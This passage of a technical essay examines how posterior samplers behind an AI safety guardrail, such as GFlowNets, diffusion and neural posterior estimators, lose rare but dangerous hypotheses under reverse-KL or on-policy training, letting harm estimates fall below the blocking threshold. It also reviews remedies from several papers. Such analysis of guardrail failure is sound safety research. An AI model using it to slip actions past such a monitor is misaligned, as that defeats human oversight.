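| 0.67, 0.32, 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.0091 |
| 0.605, 0.394, 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.014 | just under 0.001 |
| 0.606, 0.394, 0.000001 | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.0001 |
| 0.606, 0.394, 0 | 0.010 | infinite | 0.0001 |

In the second row, C has a tenth of its correct probability. This brings the harm estimate just below the guardrail's threshold of 0.001, and it produces a smaller reverse KL than the harmless shift does.

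Researchers often call forward KL "mode-covering" because its penalty is infinite when a model gives zero probability to a hypothesis the posterior supports. But most networks never output an exact zero, and the penalty for a small nonzero probability is modest. Each tenfold cut in C's probability adds about 0.01 × ln 10, or 0.023. At one in a million the total penalty is 0.082, roughly the same as for raising A from 0.60 to 0.78 and lowering B by the same amount. For a hypothesis with a posterior of 0.0001, each tenfold cut would add only 0.00023.

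Forward KL limits how much probability a mode can lose, but the limit is loose. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on tuning diffusion models, uses Pinsker's inequality to show that no mode can fall short of its correct probability by more than the square root of half the forward KL. With a forward KL of 0.01, the permitted shortfall is 0.07, seven times C's entire posterior probability. This bound guarantees that C keeps some probability only if forward KL is below 0.0002.

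### How strongly training pulls a hypothesis back

Training follows the gradient of the loss, so the slope matters as well as the cost. Suppose the sampler stores one adjustable score $z_i$ for each theory and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, $q_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiating the two divergences gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{reverse KL}}{\partial z_i} = q_i\left(\log\frac{q_i}{p_i} - \text{reverse KL}\right) \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{forward KL}}{\partial z_i} = q_i - p_i$$

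When C's probability is 0.000001, the log-ratio is about −9.2. Reverse KL multiplies the log-ratio by $q_i$, which gives a gradient of about −0.000009. The forward KL gradient is about −0.01, a thousand times larger. Both gradients are negative, so a training step with either one raises C's score. But with a step size of 1, doubling C's probability takes about 46 steps with forward KL and about 37,000 with reverse KL.

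In the harmless shift, with A at 0.67 and B at 0.32, the reverse KL gradient on A's score is about 0.067, roughly 7,000 times the gradient on C's score in the faulty sampler. Training therefore corrects the harmless shift quickly and leaves the dangerous error almost unchanged, even though the two errors add about the same amount to the loss.

A sampler can also miss C from the start. An untrained network might give C a probability of about a third when there are only three theories, but when the hypotheses are all the causal graphs on ten variables, it gives almost every graph a negligible probability, so C begins in the flat region where the gradient is tiny. A real network also shares its weights among all hypotheses, so updates that improve A can lower C's probability.

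### Trajectory balance on the sampler's own draws

Trajectory balance may not avoid the problem when a sampler trains on its own draws. The loss on the path to C is about 85, but the sampler takes that path so rarely that C adds only 0.000085 to the average loss.

The gradient shrinks in the same way. Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022), in *GFlowNets and variational inference*, derive the equivalence with reverse KL in full. For a whole path $\tau$ to the hypothesis $h$, with forward probability $P_F(\tau)$ and backward probability $P_B(\tau \mid h)$, differentiating the loss and averaging over the sampler's own paths gives

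$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P_F}\big[\nabla \mathcal{L}_{TB}(\tau)\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P_F}\left[\log\frac{Z\,P_F(\tau)}{R(h)\,P_B(\tau \mid h)}\;\nabla \log P_F(\tau)\right]$$

The factor $Z$ only adds a constant to the logarithm, which contributes nothing to the average because the path probabilities always sum to 1 and the gradient of that sum is zero. The remaining terms equal exactly twice the gradient of the reverse KL between the sampler's paths and the correct distribution over paths. In the running example, with one path to each theory, the loss of 85 gives an expected gradient of about −0.000018 on C's score.

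*Improved off-policy training of diffusion samplers* (2024) states the same result for samplers that produce continuous quantities. Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, extend it from the squared log-ratio to any suitable convex function of the log-ratio. When the sampler is trained on its own draws, the expected gradient of each such loss equals the gradient of a corresponding divergence, from a family that includes both KLs.

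The learned value of $Z$ then hides the gap. In the running example the correct value is 0.01, but a sampler that hardly ever draws C settles on about 0.0099, the combined reward of A and B. With that value, the loss on the paths to A and B is almost exactly zero. In *Boosted GFlowNets*, Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026) prove that when the average loss over a sampler's own paths is exactly zero, the sampler reproduces the correct reward for every object it can generate but may still be unable to generate some others.

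### What draws from another source change

On-policy training uses the sampler's own draws, while off-policy training uses draws from any other source. Trajectory balance allows either. If another source supplies the path to C once in every hundred draws, the size of the expected gradient on C's score rises ten-thousandfold, from about 0.000018 to about 0.18.

Using the same draws for reverse KL does not change its gradient estimate on average. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) explains that an unbiased estimate must weight each path by the sampler's probability for it divided by the other source's probability. For C, that weight is 0.000001/0.01, or 0.0001, which exactly cancels the extra visits. The weights also vary greatly between paths, which makes the estimate noisy.

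Whitammer and colleagues compared these options on causal graphs. For each experiment they generated 100 observations from a random graph, enumerated the exact posterior, and measured each sampler's mismatch with it by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. The results for five variables were:

| Training method | Mismatch with the exact posterior |
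|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, off-policy | 0.00054 |
| Trajectory balance, on-policy | 0.277 |
| Reverse KL, on-policy | 0.306 |
| Reverse KL, off-policy with weights | 0.656 |

The two on-policy methods perform about equally badly, as expected from their shared gradient. Trajectory balance trained off-policy has an average mismatch of 0.00054. Losing hypotheses with a total mass of ε produces a mismatch of at least about 0.35ε, so this sampler lost at most about 0.16% of the posterior on average. Losing a hypothesis like theory C would have produced a mismatch of about 0.0035.

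But with five variables, there are so few graphs that a training run can visit a large share of them. In bigger spaces, the main difficulty is choosing the source of training samples. Fawkes and Hartford's proof, like the earlier one for trajectory balance, requires only that the source have a non-zero chance of drawing everything the posterior supports, and a source that draws C once in a billion samples meets that condition.

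### Easy and hard regions

How much C contributes to training depends on how often the training source draws it. Dall'Antonia and colleagues divide all paths into an easy region $E$, which training reaches often, and a hard region $H$. If $Q$ is the distribution that supplies the training paths, the average loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\mathcal{L}] = Q(E)\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L} \mid E] + Q(H)\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L} \mid H]$$

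The network usually fits the easy region first, so the first term falls towards zero. The remaining loss is then in the second term, which is proportional to $Q(H)$. The loss inside the hard region may be large, but if training rarely samples that region, the updates are rare and weak. In tests on artificial targets, the error of a single GFlowNet levelled off once the network had fitted the easy modes.

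With on-policy training, $Q(H)$ is the sampler's own probability for the hard region. If the sampler gives C a low probability, it rarely draws C, so training does little to correct that probability and it stays low. The expected gradient of −0.000009 also averages over very unequal updates. With batches of 1,000 draws, about 999 batches in 1,000 contain no C, and the remaining one produces a sudden large update.

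Off-policy training breaks the loop only if the other source includes samples from the hard region. Choosing causal graphs on ten variables uniformly at random would not be enough, because at a million graphs per second, a given graph would turn up about once in 130,000 years. Dall'Antonia and colleagues add that in many problems most random objects are invalid, so even producing a uniform sample is hard. Exploration therefore needs some guidance about where to look.

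### Collapse in samplers that could have been exact

Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024), in *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*, studied the loop in a very simple case. Their target had two round clusters of points, one with a third of the probability and the other with two thirds. They used reverse KL to train a normalizing flow, a network that reshapes simple random noise into a target distribution. The network learned both clusters when each was 2.5 units from the centre, but at 3.1 units it could end up with only one.

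To find out why, they replaced the network with a sampler that has two movable clusters with adjustable weights, and can therefore match the target perfectly. Both clusters may start to drift towards the same target cluster. When one arrives, the other's weight begins to fall. Updates to a cluster's position are proportional to its weight, so the second cluster slows down just when it needs to move away. This is the same factor $q_i$ as before, but here it scales the updates to a position instead of a score.

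If the target clusters are close together, the second cluster eventually recovers, but the recovery time grows exponentially with the square of the distance between them. Beyond a critical distance, the second cluster never recovers. Soletskyi and colleagues also trained flows in up to 128 dimensions and found that the critical distance shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. Restarting from a different random state sometimes avoided the collapse. A mode doesn't have to be rare to be dropped, since the one lost in the two-dimensional example held a third of the probability.

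A later analysis found a similar trap when all the target's modes were equally probable. Brandon, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models*, used reverse KL to train simple linear flows that could represent their targets exactly. In some runs the flow learned every mode, but in others it mapped two starting modes to the same destination and left a target mode empty. They showed that the second outcome is a stable end point, so small disturbances do not move the sampler out of it.

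These models are far simpler than a network that writes theories of the world. Language models, the planned starting point for the Scientist AI, provide evidence on a larger scale. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on problems with several correct answers that a program could check and tell apart. Before training, the model Qwen2.5-3B solved 73 of 128 unseen Python problems in more than one way. After one form of training, it did so for as few as 22. Across three training methods and five kinds of problem, the variety of that model's correct answers fell in 14 of 15 comparisons.

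D'Aliberti and colleagues explain the loss by the same loop, in which an answer with a small early lead appears more often in the model's attempts and so receives more reinforcement. They prove that as an answer becomes rare, its chance of appearing and its expected gradient both approach zero. Drawing more samples recovered few of the lost answers. With 512 attempts per problem, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found between one and four solutions on average to Python problems that had several hundred.

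These experiments, however, reward every correct answer equally, so nothing in their objective favours keeping more than one. A posterior sampler's objective specifies the correct proportion for each. The experiments are good evidence that the loop operates in large models, but they don't show how much a sampler trained towards the posterior would lose.

### A better loss with the same draws

Changing the loss to forward KL does not remove the data problem. Without draws from the posterior, one can estimate forward KL by weighting each of the sampler's own draws by p/q. For C the weight is 0.01/0.000001, or 10,000. On average this gives the full forward KL gradient of 0.01, but all of it comes from the one draw in a million that is C, so a training run that never draws C gets no benefit from the better loss.

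Guo, Choi and colleagues (2025) show a collapse of this kind in *Proximal Diffusion Neural Sampler*. Their target is the Ising model, a standard model of a magnet, on a 24 × 24 grid. Each site has a spin of +1 or −1, and neighbouring spins tend to agree. At the low temperature they chose, nearly all the probability is split equally, by symmetry, between grids with almost all spins positive and grids with almost all spins negative.

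Guo and colleagues trained an existing type of diffusion sampler, which starts with a blank grid and fills in the spins, on a forward KL loss estimated from the sampler's own weighted samples. The paper once calls this loss "reverse-KL", but its formula is the forward KL defined here. The sampler quickly collapsed to one of the two modes, and further training on its own samples reinforced the collapse. They explain that only a few samples have substantial weights early in training, so the loss concentrates on whichever mode those samples happen to reach. Since the sampler can lose a mode with half of the probability this way, a mode with 1% is clearly at risk too.

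Their remedy is to approach the target in stages. Each stage has an intermediate target, a geometric blend of the sampler's current distribution and the final one:

$$p_k \;\propto\; q_{k-1}^{\,1/(\eta+1)}\; p^{\,\eta/(\eta+1)}$$

Here $q_{k-1}$ is the sampler after the previous stage and $\eta$ is the step size. A small $\eta$ keeps the next target close to the current sampler, so the weights are more even and no single mode dominates the loss, but progress is slower. If a sampler begins with A, B and C at a third each, its target for C is about 0.067 halfway to the posterior and reaches 0.01 only at the end. The sampler therefore trains on many samples of C while C is still common.

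With this change, the sampler's average spin on the low-temperature Ising model was within 0.009 of the exact value of zero, and its error in the correlations between spins was 0.005. A sampler stuck in one mode would get the average wrong. On the related Potts model, where each site takes one of four values, the error in the corresponding average was 0.0008, compared with 0.76 for a standard MCMC method. On the low-temperature Ising model, however, the MCMC method was more accurate than the sampler.

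The main modes in both benchmarks are equally probable by symmetry, so the results show that the staged method can keep modes with a half or a quarter of the probability, but they do not test a mode with 1%. The method also can keep only modes that the starting sampler already covers. If training began with C at one in a million, a first stage with $\eta = 1$ would set C's target probability to about one in 10,000. This would reduce the weight on C from 10,000 to 100, but the sampler would still draw C only once in a million attempts.

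### Training on simulated pairs

Neural posterior estimation draws a hypothesis from the prior, simulates a dataset from it, and trains a network to assign the hypothesis a high probability given the dataset. Training therefore doesn't use the sampler's own draws. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (Olischläger, Jedhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form, in which the network minimises the average of a scoring rule over pairs of hypotheses and datasets simulated this way.

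With the logarithm as the score, this training minimises forward KL, averaged over datasets. Drawing a hypothesis and then simulating a dataset from it gives pairs with the same distribution as drawing a dataset first and then a hypothesis from its exact posterior. Every pair therefore includes an exact posterior draw. Minimising forward KL requires such draws, and a GFlowNet doesn't have them. But each draw belongs to a simulated dataset, which is unlikely to be the guardrail's real one.

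The network no longer affects how often C appears, so low probability and few visits don't reinforce each other. C appears at its prior rate of 0.2 across all simulated datasets. But the pairs that matter most combine C with data like the real data $D$, and these appear at a rate of only 0.2 × 0.0005 = 0.0001, the prior times the likelihood. In 100,000 simulations, there would be about ten such pairs for C, compared with 600 for A and 390 for B. In 10,000 simulations, the expected number for C is one, and there is a 37% chance of none. Olischläger and colleagues used 10,000 to 100,000 simulations in the simplest of their experiments.

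Simulations are much less likely to include a complicated theory. One that takes 30 bits to write down has only about a one in 11,000 chance of appearing even once in 100,000 simulations. The approach also requires simulating whole datasets. For a theory of the world, producing a realistic record of everything observed may be much harder than scoring the existing record.

Even when the training data contains a rare hypothesis at the correct rate, a network learns it late. Brandon and colleagues trained samplers by flow matching, a method that learns from samples of the target distribution, and found no stable collapse in the linear case. But the samplers learned the modes one at a time, starting with the largest. In linear models, the time to learn a mode is inversely proportional to its probability. In a small non-linear network, the time grew more slowly as probability fell, scaling as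 the probability to the power −0.72 for modes with 4% to 16% of the total probability.

A mode with the probability of C would take 60 times as long to learn as one with the probability of A under the linear rule, and about 19 times as long under the non-linear rule. A mode with a probability of 0.0001 would take 6,000 times as long under the linear rule and about 500 times as long under the non-linear rule. The non-linear figures assume that the rule holds below the measured range. A team that stops training when the loss looks flat may have stopped on the plateau before the network learns the next mode. Brandon and colleagues call this "effective collapse", because for a fixed training budget the result is the same as if the mode had been lost.

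Training can also fail in a way specific to neural posterior estimation. The network usually has two parts, one that condenses the dataset into a short list of numbers and one that turns this list into a posterior. Olischläger and colleagues show that if some of the numbers carry no useful information early on, the second part learns to ignore them. The first part then receives almost no gradient to make them informative, and the network falls back on the prior for the quantities they should have described. Training escapes this state slowly, if at all, though adding losses on the condensed numbers fixed the problem in all but one of their case studies.

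The effect of ignoring the data on a guardrail depends on whether the data counts for or against the dangerous theory. In the running example, the data counts against C, so ignoring it would leave C at its prior of 0.2 instead of lowering it to 0.01, and the guardrail would be too cautious. If the data should raise a dangerous theory from a prior of 0.0001 to 0.01, ignoring it would leave that theory at 0.0001. If the theory gave the action the same 0.9 probability of harm, and every other theory gave 0.0001, the averaging rule would estimate the probability of harm at about 0.0002 and allow the action.

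## Training methods that improve coverage

How quickly training restores theory C depends on how often it visits C and how strongly each visit corrects the network. Researchers have tried to increase one or both by changing the loss, choosing training samples differently, training again on what the first sampler missed, and adding Monte Carlo methods. Most of their experiments count high-scoring objects or measure total error. Neither is very informative about a hypothesis like C, because C's score is one-sixtieth of A's and dropping C entirely would misplace only 1% of the probability.

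### Losses that penalise neglect more heavily

The trajectory balance loss is $u^2$, where $u$ is a log-ratio that is negative when the sampler under-weights a path. On the path to C, $u$ is about −9.2. Hu, Zhang and colleagues observe in *Beyond Squared Error* (2024) that most GFlowNets use the square because there was little theory to guide any other choice. Like Fawkes and Hartford, they match each loss to a divergence, so a designer can choose the divergence first and then derive the loss. Dall'Antonia and colleagues describe the alternatives to the square as "zero-avoiding", meaning they heavily penalise the sampler for assigning near-zero probability where the posterior is larger.

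For a sampler trained on its own draws, the loss that corresponds to forward KL is

$$e^{-u} + u - 1$$

This loss is zero when $u$ is zero. It grows exponentially as the sampler under-weights a path, but only linearly as it over-weights one. On the path to C, the loss is about 9,990, compared with 85 for the squared loss, and a single visit produces a gradient on C's score about 540 times as large.

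Like forward KL estimated from the sampler's own draws, the new loss has no effect until training draws C. When C appears, the update is huge and can undo what the network has learned about A and B. Capping the size of each update, as training code often does, would discard most of the extra pull. A zero-avoiding loss is therefore more useful with a source that supplies C regularly, because $u$ then never becomes so extreme.

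### Noise and replay buffers

The simplest such source is noise. At each step the sampler takes a random legal action with a small probability, say 10%, and otherwise follows its policy. An empty graph on ten variables has 90 possible arrows, so noise adds any particular one about once in 900 steps. If C differs from A by one arrow that the policy never adds, noise will soon add it. If C needs four such arrows in successive steps, the chance that noise adds them all is about one in 660 billion.

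A replay buffer stores finished objects from earlier in training and reuses them, often favouring those with high rewards or high losses. A buffer that draws in proportion to reward replays a stored copy of A 60 times as often as a stored copy of C. No buffer can replay a hypothesis that training has never produced. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Teachers for Amortized Samplers*, argue that noise, replay and local search mainly find modes close to those the sampler already produces.

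### A second network that looks for errors

Kim and colleagues add a second GFlowNet, the Teacher, which generates training samples for the main one, the Student. With one path to each hypothesis, the Teacher's reward is

$$R_{\text{Teacher}}(h) = \big(c + w\,u^2\big)\,R(h)^{k}$$

Here $u$ is the Student's log-ratio, $c$ is a small constant, and $w$ is 20 if the Student gives the hypothesis too little probability and 1 otherwise. The exponent $k$ sets how strongly the Teacher favours high-reward hypotheses. If several paths lead to the same hypothesis, the method averages the logarithm of the first factor over those paths, and estimates this average from a single random path.

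Each training round takes paths from the Student, the Teacher or a replay buffer, computes the Student's loss on them, and updates both networks by trajectory balance. The Teacher's reward keeps changing as the Student improves, which can make training unstable. An optional local search helps the Teacher adapt to these changes by undoing the last steps of one of its samples and rebuilding them.

In the running example, with $k = 1$ and a negligible $c$, the Teacher's reward is about 0.17 for C and 0.0000006 for A. A fully trained Teacher would sample C almost every time, and C would appear in a large share of the Student's training paths instead of one path in a million.

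Kim and colleagues tested the method on grids where the sampler starts in one corner and moves by increasing its coordinates. Cells in a block near each corner have a reward of about 2, cells in a central block have 0.1, and the rest have 0.00001. The paper counts every cell with the top reward as a mode:

| Grid | On-policy training | Replay favouring high rewards | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 645 | 676 | 676 |
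| 256 × 256 | 734 | 2,165 | 2,453 |
| 32 × 32 × 32 × 32 | 17 | 120 | 247 |

Results on the smallest grid are weak evidence about rare modes. Each of the 676 top cells holds only about 0.14% of the probability, but the cells form four blocks with about 24% each, and a sampler that reaches one cell of a block can easily reach the others.

A sampler can find a cell without giving it the right probability. On the four-dimensional grid, training with the Teacher found 15 times as many top cells as on-policy training. But with either method, the absolute differences between the sampler's probabilities and the correct ones summed to about 1.71 over the whole grid, out of a maximum of 2.

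The results were better on a mixture of 25 Gaussians, where the researchers could sample from the target to estimate the forward KL between the correct paths and the sampler's. The forward KL was 18.3 for on-policy training, 1.8 for a buffer that favoured high losses, and 0.115 for the Teacher. However, cutting C's probability to one in a million raises the forward KL by only 0.082, so a sampler with a forward KL of 0.115 could still have dropped a hypothesis like C.

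Plots from midway through training show the Teacher concentrating on modes that the Student misses, especially those with lower rewards. A guardrail needs this focus, although the paper doesn't give the probability of those modes. In three of the four tests on molecules and biological sequences, the paper defines modes as the top 0.5% or 0.01% of rewards, which could easily exclude a hypothesis like C.

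### The chain and a simpler explorer

*Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (Malek, Sharma and Lahlou, 2025) illustrates the exploration problem with a chain of 100 states. At each state the sampler either stops or moves to the next one. The first and last states each have a reward of 101 and the others have 1, so a correct sampler would end at the last state about a third of the time. An untrained sampler that stops at each state with probability 1/2 reaches the last state about once in 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> attempts.

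On-policy training makes this worse at first because the sampler quickly learns to stop at the first state. It finds the last state only after about 190,000 paths, and probably only because the states in between have some reward, which gradually trains it to go further.

The mode in this example is hard to find because it is distant, not because it is rare. For the last state to have 1% of the probability, its reward would have to be about 2, barely higher than its neighbours' rewards. Malek and colleagues did not report a version with such a low reward.

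Their remedy is an auxiliary GFlowNet whose reward is the original reward plus a multiple of the main sampler's loss, $R + \lambda\mathcal{L}$. Each round draws paths from both networks, trains the auxiliary one on its own paths using this new reward, and trains the main one on all the paths. If $\lambda$ were 0.00007, C's loss of 85 multiplied by $\lambda$ would be about equal to A's reward, and the fully trained auxiliary network would draw C 38% of the time.

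Malek and colleagues compared their method with the adaptive Teacher on three grids. Theirs had slightly lower errors, but the differences were within the variation between runs. They also found that the Teacher's training often broke down numerically on larger grids when its settings differed from the published ones. Their simpler method was much less sensitive to its settings.

Adding the loss to the reward, rather than multiplying them, could matter more for theories of the world than it does on grids. Suppose a theory fits the data so badly that its posterior is 10<sup>−100</sup>, but the sampler gives it 10<sup>−20</sup>. Its loss is about 34,000, or 400 times C's. Correcting this error would make no difference to a guardrail, yet the additive rule sends the explorer there first. A large hypothesis space could contain an enormous number of such theories. Multiplying by the reward removes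 them, but it also reduces the weight of C. With $k$ = 1 and equal losses, the Teacher favours A over C by 60 to 1, and it favours A over a hypothesis with a posterior of 0.0001 by 6,000 to 1. (Multiplying by harm probability as well, as in a harm-tilted posterior, would favour the dangerous hypotheses.)

The loss-guided method clearly fixes the basic failure on grids. On two-dimensional grids with a mode in each corner, on-policy training had a total error of about 1.5 at all six sizes tested. A sampler that covers one corner perfectly and misses the other three has an error of exactly 1.5. On the largest grid, with 144 cells on each side, the loss-guided method reduced the total error to about 0.05, and a rival method that rewards novelty did about equally well. Dropping C would produce an error of only 0.02, so a sampler with a total error of 0.05 could still have dropped it.

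In another test, the sampler had to produce balanced strings of brackets, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket. There are 1,430 such strings of length 16, all with the same reward. In 16,000 draws, the loss-guided sampler produced 1,425 of them and the on-policy sampler produced 23. At length 48, the figures were 7,553 and 54. At length 24, however, on-policy training produced 15,309 different strings, about twice as many as the loss-guided method. Each string of length 16 has at most 0.07% of the probability, so the loss-guided method recovered objects much rarer than C. But all the balanced strings have the highest reward and follow one rule, which a network can learn from some of them and apply to the rest.

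The test on causal graphs is the closest to a guardrail's task, and its results are weak. For graphs of 5 to 13 variables, the researchers measured how well the sampler's arrow probabilities separated real arrows from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With five variables, on-policy training scored 0.72 and the loss-guided method 0.57. With 13 variables, the scores were 0.56 and 0.57. Malek and colleagues see a clear advantage for their method from nine variables upward, but most of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The test also compares samples with the true graph, not with the posterior, so it cannot detect when a sampler has dropped a plausible but false graph.

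### Regions that neither network has entered

Loss-guided exploration can use only losses that training has computed. The Teacher's reward for C is 0.17, but the Teacher can learn this only from a path that ends at C and comes from the Student, the Teacher or the buffer. If none of them produces such a path, the large loss at C has no effect on training, and the Teacher's network extrapolates the probability for C from other hypotheses.

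Large losses can lead the auxiliary network along the chain in small steps. The main sampler under-weights states just beyond those it usually reaches, so the auxiliary network learns to visit them, and the next large losses occur slightly further along.

Some hypotheses have no such trail of intermediate theories leading to them. Suppose theory C adds two mechanisms to theory A, and adding only one of them gives a theory that fits the data badly. Once the main sampler has learned to give these one-mechanism theories a low probability, their losses are small, and nothing directs the explorer to build on them. With 1,000 candidate mechanisms there are about 500,000 pairs, few enough to try at random, but there are 166 million sets of three and 41 billion sets of four. A theory in which disaster requires several safeguards to fail together could easily fit the data only when all its mechanisms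 are present.

### Exploring where the network is uncertain

A sampler's uncertainty can guide its exploration before it first visits a mode. *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (Muhammad and Lahlou, 2025) attaches a small network, called an epinet, to the sampler. The epinet takes some of the main network's internal features and a list of random numbers, and adjusts the probability of each action. One part of it learns from data and the other stays fixed at random values. Where the sampler has little experience, its policy should change more with the random numbers, so it tries more varied paths. An "enhanced" version uses one randomly chosen piece of the fixed part at a time instead of a weighted sum of all the pieces.

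On an 8 × 8 grid, both versions found all four corners within 100,000 paths, while ordinary training found only those near the start. On a 16 × 16 grid with 32,000 paths, the enhanced version found all four corners, but the basic version did about as badly as ordinary training.

The benefit nearly disappeared on larger grids. On a 128 × 128 grid, the total error after 200,000 paths was about 1.60 for ordinary training and 1.50 for both epinet versions, where 1.5 is the score for covering one corner and missing three. The epinet increased the number of different balanced strings of length 16 from 207 to 260, out of a possible 1,430.

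An epinet adds little computation, but in a space of 10<sup>18</sup> graphs almost every region is unfamiliar, and the epinet does not indicate which ones are worth visiting.

### Training on what is left over

Dall'Antonia and colleagues freeze the first sampler and train a second one on the residual reward that the first has missed. For each hypothesis, the residual is the reward minus the product of the first sampler's learned $Z$ and its probability of drawing that hypothesis. When many paths lead to the same hypothesis, the method estimates this probability from random backward paths.

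Suppose the first sampler has learned a $Z$ of 0.0099 and gives C a probability of one in a million. It accounts for nearly all the reward of A and B but almost none of C's, so the residual is close to zero for A and B and about 0.0001 for C. A second sampler fully trained on this residual would draw C almost every time and learn a $Z$ of 0.0001. When sampling from the pair, each sampler is chosen with probability proportional to its $Z$. The second sampler is therefore chosen 1% of the time, and C appears at its correct rate.

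A single loss covers two versions of the method. Write $\hat R_{\text{old}}(h)$ for the captured reward and $\hat R_{\text{new}}(\tau) = Z P_F(\tau)/P_B(\tau \mid h)$ for the new sampler's estimate from one path:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{boost}} = \left(\log\frac{\hat R_{\text{new}}(\tau) + \beta\,\hat R_{\text{old}}(h)}{R(h) - (1-\beta)\,\hat R_{\text{old}}(h)}\right)^2$$

In the "target-residual" version ($\beta$ = 0), the new sampler fits the residual directly. In the "flow-additive" version ($\beta$ = 1), the old and new rewards together must match the full reward. Both versions reduce to ordinary trajectory balance for a hypothesis the old sampler has missed completely.

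The flow-additive and target-residual losses differ on hypotheses that the old sampler already covers. If A is such a hypothesis and the new sampler adds 1% to its reward, the flow-additive loss is only 0.0001. The target-residual loss is far larger because A's residual is almost zero, so it pushes the new sampler away from A much harder. But the target-residual loss is undefined when the old sampler has captured too much of a hypothesis's reward, so the method then raises $\beta$ for that hypothesis just enough to keep the denominator positive.

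Dall'Antonia and colleagues prove that adding a sampler does no harm if the earlier ones already match the reward exactly, because the new sampler's $Z$ goes to zero. They also prove that the combination is exact if the boosted loss is zero on every path.

Real samplers do not meet these conditions. Suppose the first sampler captures 5% too little of A's reward. The leftover 0.0003 is three times C's reward, so the second sampler would draw C about a quarter of the time, which is still far more often than one in a million. For a hypothesis with a posterior of 0.0001, however, the same error would leave 300 times as much reward on A as on that hypothesis. The method can isolate a rare hypothesis only if the first sampler is accurate enough on the common ones.

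The second sampler also has to find C. When the flow-additive version trains on draws from the combined samplers, Dall'Antonia and colleagues show that its expected gradient is twice that of reverse KL, the same objective that let the first sampler lose C.

The flow-additive version was tested on a 31 × 31 grid with three reward patterns, keeping total training time equal. On two concentric rings, without added noise, a second sampler reduced the total error from about 1.6 to 0.25. On eight equal modes in a circle, two extra samplers reduced it only from 1.7 to 1.25, roughly the change from covering one mode to covering three. With 30% random actions, a single sampler did as well on this pattern as the boosted combination, with an error of about 1.0.

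The second task was to generate antimicrobial peptides of up to ten amino acids. The score was the number of different peptides that a predictive model rated at least 94% likely to be active. With 30% random actions, a single sampler found about 5,000, and adding a second sampler in the target-residual version raised this to about 60,000. The flow-additive version found only 163. This contradicts the paper's statement that boosting found more peptides in every condition, and shows that the no-harm theorem cannot be relied on in practice. Results also varied greatly between runs. Without added noise, the target-residual pair found 2,672 on average, with a standard deviation of 5,870.

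Every additional sampler makes training more expensive, because it usually requires backward paths from all the earlier ones.

### Feeding Monte Carlo samples back into training

*Reinforced Sequential Monte Carlo for Amortised Sampling* (Choi, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) trains the sampler on draws from sequential Monte Carlo, a method that builds a population of objects in parallel. At intervals, the method weights each unfinished object, and if the weights become too uneven, it copies objects with high weights and discards those with low ones. The learned sampler proposes the steps, and additional learned functions estimate how promising each unfinished object is. Training alternates between the sampler's own draws and draws from this process, and improving the sampler also improves the Monte Carlo search.

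The method also weights each object in the replay buffer by its reward divided by the sampler's probability of producing it, so that the buffer approximates the posterior. Suppose the buffer holds a million draws from the faulty sampler, and exactly one of them is C. C's weight is 0.0001/0.000001, or 100, while each of the others has a weight of about 0.0099. C then makes up 1% of the training samples drawn from the buffer, which is the correct rate, even though the sampler has produced it only once.

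One very large weight can destabilise training, so when the weights become too uneven, Choi and colleagues raise them all to a power below 1, chosen to keep the effective sample size above 5% of its maximum. In the example, this would reduce C's share to about 0.4%, still thousands of times its original rate. Buffer size is also limited. The buffers in the larger experiments held 200,000 objects, and one filled by the faulty sampler would have only an 18% chance of containing C at a given time.

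The main tests used mixtures of 40 Gaussians, each with 2.5% of the probability. The table gives the forward KL between the correct paths and the sampler's:

| Training method | Two dimensions | Five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, on-policy | 273 | 3,157 |
| With weighted buffer | 0.88 | 1,183 |
| With sequential Monte Carlo | 1.06 | 30 |
| With both | 0.89 | 2.3 |

This is strong evidence that the method recovers modes with 2.5% of the probability. In five dimensions, however, the reverse KL rose from about 5 to 11, which suggests that the sampler also puts too much probability between the modes. For a guardrail, this is usually safer than missing a mode. In five dimensions without Monte Carlo, buffers that favoured high rewards or high losses reduced the forward KL only to about 2,400 or 2,500, compared with 1,183 for the weighted buffer.

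Sequential Monte Carlo without the buffer diverged on a 50-dimensional version, and flattening the weights too little sometimes caused mode collapse. The researchers tested the buffer without sequential Monte Carlo on four molecule and sequence tasks, where it improved coverage slightly. They left Bayesian posteriors over the parameters of statistical models to future work.

Computation could be a serious obstacle when the sampled objects are theories of the world. The version with the best results evaluates the reward of unfinished objects every four steps, and each evaluation of a theory requires computing the likelihood of all the data. Resampling can also discard C before it is complete if partial versions of it fit the data badly. The larger experiments drew 80 million samples (40,000 rounds of 2,000). In that many samples, C would appear about 80 times if the sampler gave it a probability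 of one in a million, but at one in a trillion it would almost certainly never appear or enter the buffer.

### Evidence on modes with 1% or less

None of these experiments shows how much probability a sampler recovered for a separate, low-reward mode with 1% or less of the total. The closest benchmark is ManyWell, which Kim and colleagues and Choi and colleagues both used. Its 32-dimensional version combines 16 independent pairs of coordinates, each with one likely region and one less likely region. The target's formula implies that the less likely region holds about 16% of each pair's probability. Choosing one region for every pair gives 65,536 combined modes, and all but 17 of them hold less than 1% of the total probability.

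The adaptive Teacher reduced the forward KL on this target from about 263 to 1.1, so the sampler must have recovered many of these rare combinations. But a sampler can recover them by learning 16 separate choices, each with an option that has 16% probability, without ever having to find something that is rare in itself. These combinations resemble a catastrophic hypothesis made of familiar parts, but not one that depends on a concept the sampler hardly ever uses.

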